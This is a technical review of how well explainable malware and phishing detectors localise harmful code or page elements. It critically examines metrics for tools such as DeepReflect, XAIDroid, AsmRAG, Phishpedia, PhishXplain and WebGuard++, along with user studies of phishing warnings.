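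$$e_i = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{j=1}^{18}\big(x_{ij} - \hat{x}_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the block's $j$-th number and $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the restored value. DeepReflect marks every block whose error exceeds a threshold and shows the analyst the functions that contain those blocks. It also groups similar functions from different samples, so that a label an analyst gives to one function can carry over to the rest of its group.

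On three pieces of malware whose source code the researchers had, DeepReflect found 80% of the malicious components, while CAPA, a signature-based tool, found 43%. In a separate experiment on more than 26,000 malware samples, DeepReflect reduced the number of functions to read by 85% on average. This larger collection had no ground truth, so nobody knows how many malicious functions DeepReflect left unmarked. The two results therefore don't show that analysts can skip 85% of the functions and still see 80% of the malicious components.

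The autoencoder also did better than SHAP applied to a classifier trained on labelled malware. SHAP may still have described the classifier accurately, since a classifier can rely on harmless code. DeepReflect avoids that problem because it marks code by how unusual it is instead of explaining a classifier's verdict. For the same reason, it can't explain why another detector raised an alarm.

Results from a later tool suggest that DeepReflect's lead over CAPA depends on the malware used for the test. 田, 彭 and colleagues (2024), in *基于二进制重构的恶意函数异常检测方法* ("Anomaly detection method of malicious function based on binary reconstruction"), applied DeepReflect's idea to whole functions. On their data, CAPA reached a recall of about 69% and DeepReflect 80%, a gap of 11 points instead of 37. At the same 80% recall, their own tool's false-positive rate was 15.8 percentage points lower than DeepReflect's,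 which would mean about 156 fewer false positives in a program with 990 benign functions.

### Attention over sensitive calls

*Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* presents XAIDroid, a system that tries to find malicious methods (functions) in Android apps after training only on labels for whole apps. It reduces each app to a graph of calls to 688 Android functions that the researchers considered sensitive, and trains two detectors on these graphs. One is a graph attention network, and the other sends ten "agents" through the graph for 40 steps each and learns which calls they should visit.

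Both detectors give each call $i$ an attention value $A(i)$. XAIDroid adds up the values of the calls in a method $m$ and divides by the total for the app:

$$s(m) = \frac{\sum_{i \in m} A(i)}{\sum_{m'} \sum_{i \in m'} A(i)}$$

It marks the method if this share is above 0.0001 for both detectors. Averaged over nine malware variants, precision was 90.8% and recall 97.2%. Seven of the variants were real malware, with 15 hand-labelled samples each, and two came from a program that generates artificial malware. The test checks the marks against the code, so it is valid even if attention weights don't explain well how the detectors classified the samples.

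The attention may contribute less to this result than the list of 688 calls. The average graph has 84 nodes, so if attention were spread evenly, each call would get about 0.012, more than a hundred times the threshold. A method with a single listed call would therefore be marked unless that call's attention were close to zero. Comparing the result with a simple baseline that marks every method making a listed call would show how much the attention adds. One of the calls with the highest attention also joins pieces of text, which ordinary apps do constantly.

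The 105 real samples also come from only seven variants. Samples of the same variant probably share most of their malicious code, and XAIDroid had trained on hundreds of other samples from these seven. It made no mistakes on the 15 samples of one variant. The result is closer to seven independent tests than to 105. The journal version of *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention*, from May 2026, reports consistent performance on variants absent from XAIDroid's training data, which is a more demanding test.

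Adding up attention favours methods with many calls. In two of the variants, the malicious methods that XAIDroid missed contained only a few calls. It had marked the methods that call them, so an analyst who followed the calls would probably find them. In a spyware variant, XAIDroid also missed a method that reads the phone's number. An analyst could not find this one by following calls, because nothing else in the app called it, possibly because the code that uses it arrives only after installation.

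The researchers also compared XAIDroid with two older tools on the artificial malware, this time counting classes. MKLDroid always marks ten classes per app and reached 94.3% recall with 14.3% precision. These figures imply about one and a half malicious classes per app, so no tool that marks ten could reach a precision much above 15%. DexBERT reached 99.8% on both measures, ahead of XAIDroid's 91.1% precision and 98.7% recall. But DexBERT was trained on labels for individual classes, which hardly exist for real malware, and the artificial apps share much of their code.

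### Behaviours traced back from system calls

Baral, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization*, criticise CFGExplainer because its test measures only agreement with the classifier, which may have relied on a harmless trace left by the compiler. They instead want to find the code that does the harm.

The system looks for calls to Windows functions that affect files, the registry, other processes or the network, such as a call that writes a registry value. From each call it works backwards through the control-flow graph until it reaches a block where execution could have started. The chain of blocks from there to the call is a "behaviour". There can be a huge number of these chains, so the system limits the search and keeps the shortest ones.

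Two networks then classify the program. A transformer processes all the program's behaviours as a sequence, and a graph neural network processes each behaviour as a small graph. Together they identified the correct malware family, out of 43, for 99.87% of the test programs. There is no benign class, so this figure does not measure how well they distinguish malware from ordinary software.

To measure localisation, the researchers ranked the behaviours in ten samples by their contribution to the transformer's decision. They then calculated what share of the malicious behaviours was among the top $K$:

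$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|B_{\text{malicious}} \cap B_{\text{top } K}|}{|B_{\text{malicious}}|}$$

Coverage ranged from 0.80 to 1.00, with an average of 0.92. The model received the answers in advance, so these figures do not show that it can find malicious behaviours by itself.

The researchers had inspected around 50 samples of each family and written rules that give every behaviour a threat score between 0 and 1. A threshold on this score decides whether a behaviour counts as malicious. The model then gets the score as an input next to the code. It also multiplies each behaviour's vector by $1 + \alpha S_t$, where $S_t$ is the behaviour's threat score and $\alpha$ is a learned number. During training, an extra error term teaches the transformer to predict the malicious label itself. Finally, the transformer combines its output vectors $h_t$ into one vector for the program by taking an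 average weighted by the threat scores:

$$v = \sum_t w_t h_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{S_t}{\sum_j S_j}$$

A hypothetical program with five behaviours shows how this weighting affects coverage. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the transformer has learned nothing, so it produces the same vector for every behaviour.

| Behaviour | Threat score | Label | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes the registry | 1.0 | malicious | 0.38 |
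| sends data | 0.8 | malicious | 0.31 |
| starts a process | 0.7 | malicious | 0.27 |
| reads a setting | 0.1 | benign | 0.04 |
| opens a window | 0.0 | benign | 0.00 |

The contributions now differ only in their weights. The top three behaviours are the three malicious ones, so coverage is 1.00, even though the transformer can't distinguish between pieces of code. The real transformer has certainly learned something, since it recognises families well, but high coverage isn't evidence that it learned which code is malicious, because the same annotation supplied both the weights and the labels.

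Coverage also measures only recall, so a model that marked every behaviour would score 1.00. Even a limit on $K$ may not make the task hard. If a program has 12 behaviours and 10 are malicious, any ten behaviours include at least eight malicious ones, so the worst ranking still scores 0.80 at $K = 10$. To judge the published values, readers would need to know how many behaviours each sample had and how many of the top-ranked ones were benign.

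The system also rescales threat scores within each program so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which means even a harmless text editor would have a behaviour with the maximum score. In the sample of the Mydoom worm, the top ten behaviours include moving to a position in a file, writing to it and sending data over the network, all of which ordinary programs do. The researchers kept only easily interpreted categories in the top-ten lists, so the lists may look more meaningful than the full rankings would.

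A convincing experiment would remove the threat scores from the inputs, the rescaling, the average and the training error. Analysts who had not written the rules would label the behaviours in new samples, preferably from families the rules don't cover, without seeing the model's ranking. The researchers could then report precision as well as recall, and compare the model's ranking with a random one and with the threat scores alone. A simpler check would keep the trained model and shuffle the threat scores among a program's behaviours. If the ranking followed the shuffled scores, it would be coming from the annotation, but if the same code stayed at the top, the model would have learned something from the code.

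If the threat scores alone find the malicious behaviours just as well, the people who wrote the rules deserve the credit for finding them. The rules and the backward tracing could still be useful to analysts.

### Language models that read code

A language model can read decompiled code and describe what a function does. This description explains the program, but whether it also explains an alarm depends on what caused the alarm. Suppose MalConv flags a file because of its header, and a language model then finds a routine in the file that steals passwords. The language model had no access to MalConv's decision, so its description of the routine may be correct without explaining why MalConv flagged the file.

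If the language model gave the verdict itself, its written explanation may be closer to the actual reasons for the verdict, but it still needs testing. One could remove the function it cited and run the model again, although an unchanged verdict wouldn't prove that the function hadn't contributed to the original one.

*MalLoc* uses a language model to decide first whether a class carries out a particular malicious behaviour and, if so, which of its methods are involved. With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, it marked 22 of the 165 methods in the researchers' demonstration app, including all 12 malicious ones. Recall was therefore 100%, and an analyst would have about 87% fewer methods to read. The reported precision of 65% seems to be an average over the app's three behaviours, since 12 out of 22 is 55%.

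*MalLoc* also gives the model a substantial hint by looking up which behaviours are typical of the malware's family and asking only about those. In the simpler approach used for comparison, the model chose from 12 possible behaviours in one step, and its recall was 58%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the hint and not from splitting the question in two. The hint would not be available for malware that has not yet been assigned to a family. The researchers tested only one other app, a small piece of real malware, and had to check the results by hand.

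#### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, uses a language model to compare suspicious code with known malware. The system turns every function into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that functions with similar purposes should end up close together, and discards those that resemble standard library code. For each remaining function $q_i$ it retrieves the most similar functions $v_j$ from a large collection and calculates how much of the similarity comes from malware:

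$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{malware}} \mathrm{sim}(q_i, v_j)}{\sum_{j} \mathrm{sim}(q_i, v_j)}$$

AsmRAG flags a function if $\alpha_i$ is above 0.70, and classifies the file as malicious if it flags more than 15% of the file's functions. It then selects an "anchor function", the flagged function most similar to the malware family it has identified. A language model writes an explanation that compares the anchor with its closest known relative.

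The set of flagged functions explains the verdict exactly, because the verdict is based on their count. The anchor explains much less, because removing it would lower the count by only one. In a file with 1,000 functions, AsmRAG must flag more than 150 to call the file malicious. The written explanation comes after the verdict and does not affect it.

Karbab measured a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 89.2% for individual functions. In AsmRAG's collection, a function counts as malicious if it came from a malicious file. If the test used the same rule, these figures measure how well AsmRAG recognises functions from malware, rather than functions that do harm. The two can differ in this data because several of the families, including Ramnit and Sality, infect existing programs, and an infected file can contain all the harmless functions of the original.

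The check of the written explanations is more informative. Karbab split 500 of them into 2,148 individual claims and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare each with the code of both functions. An experienced reverse engineer checked 200 of the claims separately and mostly agreed with the model.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
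| Mechanical, such as constants and loops | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Structural, such as patterns of system calls | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behavioural, such as the role in an attack | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| All | 2,148 | 91.1% | 6.3% | 2.6% |

The overall error rate of 2.6% is low, but half of the claims are about details such as registers and constants. Claims about what the code is for, which an analyst is most likely to repeat in a report, were unsupported about 14 times as often. In a second check, on programs with available source code, 11 of 527 references to a specific algorithm or constant (2.1%) were invented. Typically, the language model had given a well-known name to code that did something similar.

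Both checks test whether the description fits the chosen function, but not whether the function is malicious. Karbab also reports a "localisation rate" of 0.97 for AsmRAG and 0.04 for SHAP applied to a detector that uses file-wide measurements. The rate is the share of explanations that point to a specific place in the file, right or wrong, so a tool that picked a function at random would score 1.00.

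#### Malaika and Claude Code

An agent is a language model that can use tools and decide what to look at next. *Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents with separate jobs to analyse Android malware. One investigates a suspicious method and proposes what it does, and another sends the proposal back if the code doesn't support it. The agents also look up possible matches in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The researchers compared Malaika with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent.

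On one sample of the GolfSpy spyware, Malaika and Claude Code each named eight correct techniques. Malaika also named three incorrect ones, and Claude Code nine. The list of correct answers described the GolfSpy family as a whole, not this sample. In the researchers' own judgement, three of Claude Code's nine errors and one of Malaika's three were real behaviours that the list left out or filed under another technique. That leaves six errors for Claude Code, one of them borderline, and two for Malaika. Most of Claude Code's errors were misinterpretations of something that was in the code. For example, it classified lightly disguised text as an encrypted connection.

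The two systems perform quite differently on 20 samples, although they look equally thorough on the single sample. The counts below are averages over three runs.

| System | Correct techniques | Incorrect techniques | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 | 37 | 67.6% | 24.6% |
| Malaika with GPT-5.4 | 64 | 57 | 42.1% | 22.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 159 | 110 | 59.0% | 51.3% |
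| Claude Code with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 209 | 15.7% | 12.7% |

Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found more than twice as many correct techniques as Malaika, but also three times as many incorrect ones. Malaika reports fewer techniques partly because it stops once it has five accepted findings. When both tools used the same DeepSeek model, Malaika did far better than Claude Code, so the procedure around the model makes a large difference. Yet Malaika's precision fell when the researchers replaced DeepSeek with GPT-5.4, which suggests that the procedure works better with some models than others.

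None of these figures measure localisation as precision and recall over functions. The list of correct answers contains techniques but no code, so a system can get credit for "sends stolen data over the web" while pointing to the wrong method.

#### Backdoors in compiled programs

BinaryAudit, a public benchmark from the company Quesma, tests localisation. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe adding backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to take control) to open-source network programs. They compiled the programs, removed the function names, and gave the results to AI agents with standard reverse-engineering tools. In most of the detection tasks, the agent had to give the address where the malicious function starts. The researchers describe these backdoors as fairly easy for a skilled person to spot.

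Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the highest score, 49%, in the ranking on Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 46% and raised no false alarms on clean programs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro raised them in 17% of cases. The ranked models date from March 2026 or earlier. Scores had risen from 21% to 49% in the preceding year, so current models are probably considerably better.

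Across all the models, 28% of the answers about clean programs reported a problem that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, described in detail how one server would run any command hidden in a particular setting, but the server's source code doesn't do this. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, because nearly all software is harmless.

A model that rarely reports anything can also do well on clean programs. In Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4*, GPT-5.4 at its default setting had an overall pass rate of 38% but found only 2% of the backdoors. Most of its passes came from clean programs and from tasks that only require operating the tools.

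Some failures happened after the search had succeeded. The researchers had changed dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command an outsider sent in a certain kind of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but dismissed this as normal because dnsmasq has a legitimate feature that runs scripts. The function was a backdoor because the command came from an outsider, and Claude had not checked where the command came from.

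## Pointing to elements of a phishing page

A tool can mark part of a phishing page by drawing a box on a screenshot, which is far easier to check than an address in a compiled program. Some detectors look for a company's logo in the screenshot. Others parse the HTML as a tree, while language models process it as text and generate a warning about what they find. Depending on the tool, the box may mark something that caused the alarm, something that does harm, or neither.

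### Logos that don't match the domain

*Phishpedia* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a screenshot detector that needs no phishing pages for training. One network finds logos and input boxes in the screenshot, and the detector keeps the logo with the highest confidence. A second network turns that logo into 2,048 numbers and compares them with the stored logos of 181 brands that phishers often imitate. The detector raises an alarm if it recognises the brand but the page is on the wrong domain:

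$$\text{alarm} \iff \mathrm{sim}(\ell, \ell_b) > 0.83 \ \text{ and } \ d \notin D_b$$

Here $\ell$ is the logo on the page, $\ell_b$ is a stored logo of brand $b$, $d$ is the page's domain and $D_b$ is the list of domains the brand uses. On about 29,500 phishing pages and 30,000 benign ones, Phishpedia caught 87.1% of the phishing pages, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct.

Attribution is easy with such a simple rule. If the fake bank page imitates a brand on the list, the alarm depends on both the copied logo and the domain bank-login.example. Removing the logo or moving the page to the bank's real domain would stop it. The logo is not malicious in itself, since it causes no alarm on the bank's real page. A box around the logo therefore leaves out part of the reason for the alarm, which is that the logo doesn't match the domain in the address bar.

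Phishpedia also draws boxes around the input fields. The *Phishpedia* project page calls the result a "causal visual annotation", but that description is true only of the logo. *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) points out that Phishpedia doesn't use the input boxes to reach its verdict, so the alarm would remain if every field disappeared. On the fake bank page, the annotated screenshot would therefore mark a harmless logo and two harmful fields, without showing the analyst which are harmful or that only the logo caused the alarm. The form's foreign address and the hidden script would be unmarked, because neither is visible in a screenshot.

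The marked logo is probably most useful when the alarm is wrong. Phishpedia flagged one harmless website because its logo resembled that of Navy Federal, an American credit union, and another because it had an Instagram logo in the corner. *KnowPhish* (2024) reports the same mistake on harmless pages that display the logo of their web-hosting company. In all these cases the box correctly shows which logo caused the alarm, so an analyst can quickly dismiss the alarm.

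A detector can also flag a phishing page correctly but name the wrong brand. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) tested PhishZoo, an older logo matcher, on a sample of phishing pages. It detected 76.13% of them, but its rate of identifying the right brand was only 9.59%. The detection rate alone would not have shown that most of its explanations were wrong. Phishpedia did much better in its designers' own test, naming the right brand for 99.2% of the phishing pages it caught.

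Liu and colleagues' detector, PhishIntention, also requires the page to ask for a password or similar details, or to lead to a page that does. This removes most false alarms caused by stray logos. In a two-month search of new websites, PhishIntention raised 139 false alarms, compared with Phishpedia's 1,033, and found 1,942 real phishing pages, compared with Phishpedia's 2,071. It highlights the region that asks for credentials, which now affects the verdict, and overlays a heat map showing how much the decision about credentials changes when parts of the image change. But the bank's real login page would get the same highlight, because the form is harmful only on a domain that doesn't belong to the bank.

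The harmful element may also be on another page. When Liu and colleagues sorted the 29,496 phishing pages from the Phishpedia study, 86.1% asked for credentials directly and 11.2% only linked to a page that did. On pages that only link, PhishIntention looks for the button or link that leads to the credential page and clicks on it. In screenshots of 3,310 such pages, it marked the right one 83.1% of the time. Marking this element is closer to localisation than matching logos is, because the element takes the victim to the page where the credentials are stolen.

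*VORTEX* (2024) presents a detector designed to explain how a screenshot imitates a particular brand, and compares several attribution methods for doing so. Such an explanation can be more informative than a box around a logo, because a phishing page may also copy the brand's colours or layout. But it is less useful for telling the copy from the original when the copy is better, because a heat map of the resemblance would mark the same places on a perfect copy as on the real page.

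Screenshot detectors have continued to improve. *PhishVision2.0* (Oneto, 2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of 98.8% on 3,625 screenshots, meaning that a random malicious page scores higher than a random benign one 98.8% of the time. But these detectors still depend on a recognisable brand. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) notes that a plain login form with no logo provides very little evidence for such a model. Lin and colleagues found no logo on 70 of 5,000 phishing pages and argued that such attacks are unlikely to succeed, since visitors may not know which password to enter.

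### Nodes of the HTML tree

A detector that reads HTML could in principle point to elements that a screenshot doesn't show, such as a script. SpecularNet, a current example, reads only tags, attribute names and the domain. It makes each attribute a separate node under its tag, so the fake bank page becomes 17 nodes: nine tags, seven attributes and the domain. Its explanations could so distinguish a form's "action" attribute from the form itself, but not one action address from another.

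After three rounds of message passing, SpecularNet keeps the 20% of nodes that it ranks highest, always including the root. On the fake bank page, that leaves three or four nodes. It then passes information up the tree from children to parents until it reaches the root, and back down again to reconstruct each node. As in DeepReflect, the malware tool that marks unfamiliar code, a large reconstruction error is a sign of trouble. But Song and colleagues train SpecularNet on phishing pages too, and deliberately push the average error up on those and down on benign ones:

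$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes that remain and $e_i$ is the error for node $i$, calculated as in DeepReflect. SpecularNet's verdict is the average of two probabilities. It computes one from $\varepsilon$ alone and the other with a small network whose inputs are the average errors for each position in the nodes' vectors.

So one can trace part of the output to individual elements. Node $i$ contributes exactly $e_i/N$ to the average error, and a tool could draw boxes around the elements with the largest contributions. Gradients would approximate each element's contribution to the other probability.

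It is much less certain that these boxes would mean anything. SpecularNet discards about 800 of the roughly 1,000 nodes on a median page, so those nodes have no reconstruction error, though they may still have influenced the remaining nodes through earlier message passing. The domain name at the root can also affect errors throughout the tree, so a large error at the footer may come from a suspicious domain.

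Training doesn't help either, because it rewards a high average error on phishing pages wherever the errors occur. If four nodes remain, errors of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give the same average as four errors of 2. The network could therefore reconstruct the login form perfectly and fail on the footer without raising the part of the training loss that depends on $\varepsilon$.

Nobody seems to have tested whether SpecularNet's errors point to particular elements of a page. Song and colleagues measured how well it detects phishing, how fast it runs and how it copes with altered pages. In one of their experiments, a version without the domain name still classified 90.1% of pages in one test set correctly, compared with 93.9% for the full version. This suggests that tags and attribute names alone are enough for most verdicts, in which case a faithful explanation would often mark harmless features of a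 phishing kit's layout. However, the full version may rely on the domain more than this comparison suggests, because a network without it has to learn to use other clues.

The errors would need the same checks as any other explanation: a deletion test with a random baseline for attribution, and a comparison with hand-marked harmful elements for localisation. WebGuard++, by Tian and colleagues, instead looks for threats in smaller subgraphs of the page.

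### Warnings written by a language model

PhishXplain, which Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025) present in *Explain, Don’t Just Warn!*, replaces the browser's generic phishing warning with one that explains what is wrong with the page. It starts only after another tool, such as Google Safe Browsing, has flagged the page. A browser extension then collects the page's address and source code, and a program on the user's own computer puts numbered markers around certain elements, with the address as element 0.

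A small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, then picks up to four features from a table of 26, such as spelling errors or a request for sensitive information, and gives the number of the element where each one occurs. It then completes a template sentence for each feature with details such as the misspelt words. The program draws coloured boxes around the chosen elements and displays the screenshot next to the sentences. The whole process takes about five seconds.

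PhishXplain numbers ten kinds of element: paragraphs, headings, links, embedded frames, forms, buttons, input fields, list items and two kinds of list. It does not number images or scripts, so on the fake bank page it could mark the login form but not the copied logo or the hidden script.

#### What the 94% and 96% measure

The researchers ran PhishXplain for a month in early 2025 on addresses that PhishTank, a public database of phishing reports, had verified as phishing.

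| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses visited | 8,752 |
| Flagged by Google Safe Browsing | 7,091 |
| PhishXplain produced a warning | 6,659 (94% of those flagged) |
| Indicators checked by hand, from 500 sites | 1,368 |
| Indicators judged correct | 1,316 (96%) |

The 94% is the share of flagged sites for which PhishXplain produced any explanation, right or wrong. The share falls to 76% of all the addresses visited, because Google never flagged 1,661 of them. Saha Roy and colleagues attribute the misses to sites where the deception ran only on the server, for example through redirects in a login service, and nothing suspicious was visible on the page. No tool that reads only the page's source could point to the cause on such sites.

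The 96% measures whether the named features fitted the site, not whether PhishXplain pointed to the right element. The researchers had tested that earlier, while choosing a language model. Two experts reviewed PhishXplain's output for 100 phishing sites. On average, 87% of the features it named were present, and it located the right piece of HTML for 88%. A model with 70 billion parameters located the right HTML for 94%, but took a minute per page on an ordinary processor.

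A detector can also identify a feature correctly without finding what makes the page harmful. A request for a card number is part of the theft, but a spelling mistake is only a clue, and correcting it would leave the page just as dangerous. Several of the 26 features are clues of this kind, including poor design and a false sense of urgency.

#### An explanation of someone else's alarm

Like a language model that reads a program after MalConv has flagged it, PhishXplain has no access to the reasons the page was flagged. Saha Roy and colleagues describe Google Safe Browsing as relying mainly on lists of known bad addresses, so it may have flagged the fake bank page only because somebody reported bank-login.example. If PhishXplain then marks the login form, it has identified a harmful element but not the reason Google flagged the page.

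This matters most for false alarms. The evaluation didn't cover them, because every address was a confirmed phishing site. If Google flags a harmless shop by mistake, the correct explanation is that its address was on a list. PhishXplain would instead look for suspicious features in the shop's page, and might present an ordinary login form as one. Running it on harmless pages with a false phishing alert would show how often this happens.

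Having the same model judge the page and explain its verdict avoids the mismatch. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) gives a model the address and the HTML, and asks for a risk score from 0 to 10 and a short reason. The reason still needs testing, as with language models that analyse malware. The instructions list common signs of phishing, so a model could repeat one of these as its reason even if something else determined the score. According to the instructions, the HTML may also be cut short and scripts may be missing, and the model can't point to a script it never received.

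### Element-level data

Testing how well any of these tools localises harmful elements requires phishing pages on which someone has marked those elements. Pages without such marks are plentiful. *PhiShark2026* (2026), for example, provides raw evidence from 67,502 website scans, 33,387 of them from phishing feeds, but its labels apply to whole pages. Many older collections don't include the page itself. *PhreshPhish* (2025) searched five popular data repositories and found 63 phishing datasets, of which only six contained both URLs and HTML.

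A few collections do have marks on individual elements:

| Who made it | Pages | What the marks show |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | about 30,000 benign | logos and input boxes |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 phishing | the brand's logo |
| Liu and colleagues | 9,010 screenshots | about 130,000 logos, buttons, input boxes, text labels and other blocks |
| Liu and colleagues | 3,310 phishing | the button or link that leads to a request for credentials |
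| Saha Roy and colleagues | 100 phishing | visible phishing cues, used to check the chosen HTML |

Most of these marks record an element's type but not whether it does harm, so an input box gets the same label on the bank's page and on the fake one. The 3,310 buttons come closest to ground truth for localisation, but they cover only phishing pages that ask for credentials one click later. None of the collections marks hidden scripts or the addresses to which forms send their data, so no existing collection could confirm that a detector was right to mark both the form and the script on the fake bank page.

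Saha Roy and colleagues had two people code 1,000 phishing sites to build their table of features. The coders found four or fewer features on 998 of the sites, which suggests that marking visible cues by hand is manageable. Marking the harmful elements would take longer, because someone has to work out where the data goes.

### Do such warnings help users?

Saha Roy and colleagues tested PhishXplain's warnings on 150 people, half of whom saw generic warnings instead. Each person looked at four phishing sites with warnings and then judged screenshots of eight new sites, four phishing and four genuine, without warnings.

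| Correct judgements | PhishXplain warnings | Generic warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | 87% | 60% |
| Genuine sites | 74% | 65% |

The difference on phishing sites is large and statistically significant, while the difference on genuine sites is just short of significance (p = 0.055). People who had seen the detailed warnings also named more correct warning signs on the four phishing sites, an average of 7.8 compared with 5.5, so they didn't simply become suspicious of everything.

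The researchers chose the new phishing sites to have features similar to those in the warnings, so the experiment shows that people can apply what they have just learned to similar cases, but not how they would do a month later or on other kinds of phishing. It can't separate the effect of the boxes from that of the text, because the detailed warnings had both and the generic ones had neither. A third group with the text but no boxes would show whether pointing to an element helps.

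Saha Roy and colleagues report that beginners gained the most, rising from 5.0 to 6.8 correct answers out of eight, while experts hardly changed. But their published averages imply that people with intermediate knowledge did worse than beginners in both groups, an odd result that makes this breakdown doubtful.

A larger experiment by Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?*, used emails instead of web pages. Its 750 participants believed they were trying out a new email program. If they clicked a link in one of two phishing emails, they saw a warning that explained what was wrong, for example that the address ended in ".com.cz". Experts had written the explanations for 150 people, and two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, had written them for the other 600. Some explanations named the suspicious feature, while others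 described what a safe email would look like.

When the explanation named a feature, people ignored 7.5% of Claude's warnings about phishing emails and 14.6% of Llama's. Even this difference was not statistically significant in pairwise comparisons. The style of explanation also made little difference, as people ignored about 12% of the warnings that named a feature and 11% of the others. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation works better than none. Cau and colleagues cite an earlier study by Desolda and colleagues in which 150 people compared browser warnings with and without explanations and found the explained ones clearer.

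The program also showed a warning for one genuine email, to imitate a false alarm. In every group, people obeyed this warning between 86% and 90% of the time. They might have obeyed a warning without an explanation just as often, but the explanation didn't help most of them notice the mistake. The researchers had rejected two other language models, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because they couldn't get either to explain why the genuine email was supposedly dangerous.

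## Voting over subgraphs of a web page

In subgraph voting, the detector classifies different pieces of a web page, and comparing the pieces it labels malicious with those it labels benign should show where the problem is. The explanation therefore comes from the verdict itself, whereas PhishXplain explains a page only after another tool has flagged it. WebGuard++, which Tian and colleagues presented in June 2025, applies subgraph voting to phishing pages. They describe it as the first detector of its kind that can trace a malicious verdict to components of the page.

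### From one page to five votes

WebGuard++ reads the URL and the HTML of a page. Two pretrained language models process the URL, one of them character by character to catch misspellings such as "paypa1". For the HTML, WebGuard++ starts from the DOM tree and describes each node with 100 numbers.

WebGuard++ then splits the nodes into groups using a hash function, which turns any string into a number that looks random but is always the same for that string. If $S_v$ is the identifier of node $v$, $H$ is the hash function and $T$ is the number of groups, the node goes into group

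$$t = \big(H(S_v) \bmod T\big) + 1$$

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already divided graphs with this formula in *GNNCert*, but their purpose was to prove that a majority vote can withstand a limited number of changes to a graph.

Suppose the nine nodes of the fake bank page have the identifiers 0 to 8 in page order, $H$ is the common hash function MD5, and $T$ is 5. The groups are then:

| Group | Nodes |
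|---|---|
| 1 | body, password field, help text |
| 2 | logo, footer |
| 3 | login form, hidden script |
| 4 | user name field, button |
| 5 | none |

A subgraph consists of the nodes in one group and the edges between them. Only one of the page's eight edges remains, the one between the body and the help text. The form is no longer connected to either of its input fields. Group 5 is empty because the page is small.

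A graph neural network processes each subgraph separately and pools it into one vector. Voting then works as follows:

1. WebGuard++ draws four of the five groups at random.
2. It combines their vectors with those of the URL, using attention layers that pass information in both directions.
3. It labels this batch of four groups malicious or benign.
4. After five such rounds, it labels the page malicious if at least two of the five votes were malicious.

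The rule favours raising the alarm, since two malicious votes outweigh three benign ones.

### Detection results

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 pages from MTLP, a collection with equal numbers of benign and malicious pages, and tested WebGuard++ on 2,000 of the sampled pages. The three best competing detectors used only the URL.

| Detector | Accuracy | Phishing caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Phishing caught at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
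|---|---|---|---|
| WebGuard++ | 97.75% | 79.4% | 68.5% |
| PMANet | 97.60% | 25.5% | 21.8% |
| URLBERT | 97.35% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| TransURL | 96.95% | 38.0% | 38.0% |

WebGuard++'s lead in accuracy over PMANet amounts to three pages. The two detectors seem to have been tested on different pages, because WebGuard++'s test set contained 990 malicious pages and PMANet's contained 983. The lead is much larger at strict false-positive rates, but it depends on very few benign pages. WebGuard++'s test set had 1,010 benign pages, so a rate of 0.1% allows one false alarm and 0.01% allows none. A single benign page therefore accounts for the drop from 79.4% to 68.5% between those rates.

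The second test set had only 188 pages. With no false alarms allowed, WebGuard++ caught 27 of 71 phishing pages and URLBERT caught 28 of 82. WebGuard++ was also more accurate than PMANet (89.4% versus 85.1%), a difference of eight pages.

About half of the MTLP test pages were malicious, a far higher share than in normal browsing. In *PhreshPhish*, the best model's precision fell from 97.5% when 24% of the pages were phishing to 8.9% when 0.05% were, with recall fixed at 90%. At its standard threshold, WebGuard++ would raise about 490 correct alarms and 20,800 false ones on a million pages that included 500 phishing pages. Tian and colleagues also split their data at random, which can put pages from one phishing kit in both the training set and the test set. To avoid this, *PhreshPhish* uses test pages collected after the training pages and drops any that closely resemble a training page.

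WebGuard++ was also tested without voting on three samples of MTLP and on the smaller collection. The version with voting did better on most measures and caught more phishing at every false-positive rate tested. Some of this improvement may come from the scoring rule, which gives a page labelled malicious its highest malicious score from any round. This could push malicious pages further above the threshold whatever the groups contain. Comparing WebGuard++ with a version that applied the same rule to five randomly thinned copies of the whole page would show whether the groups themselves help.

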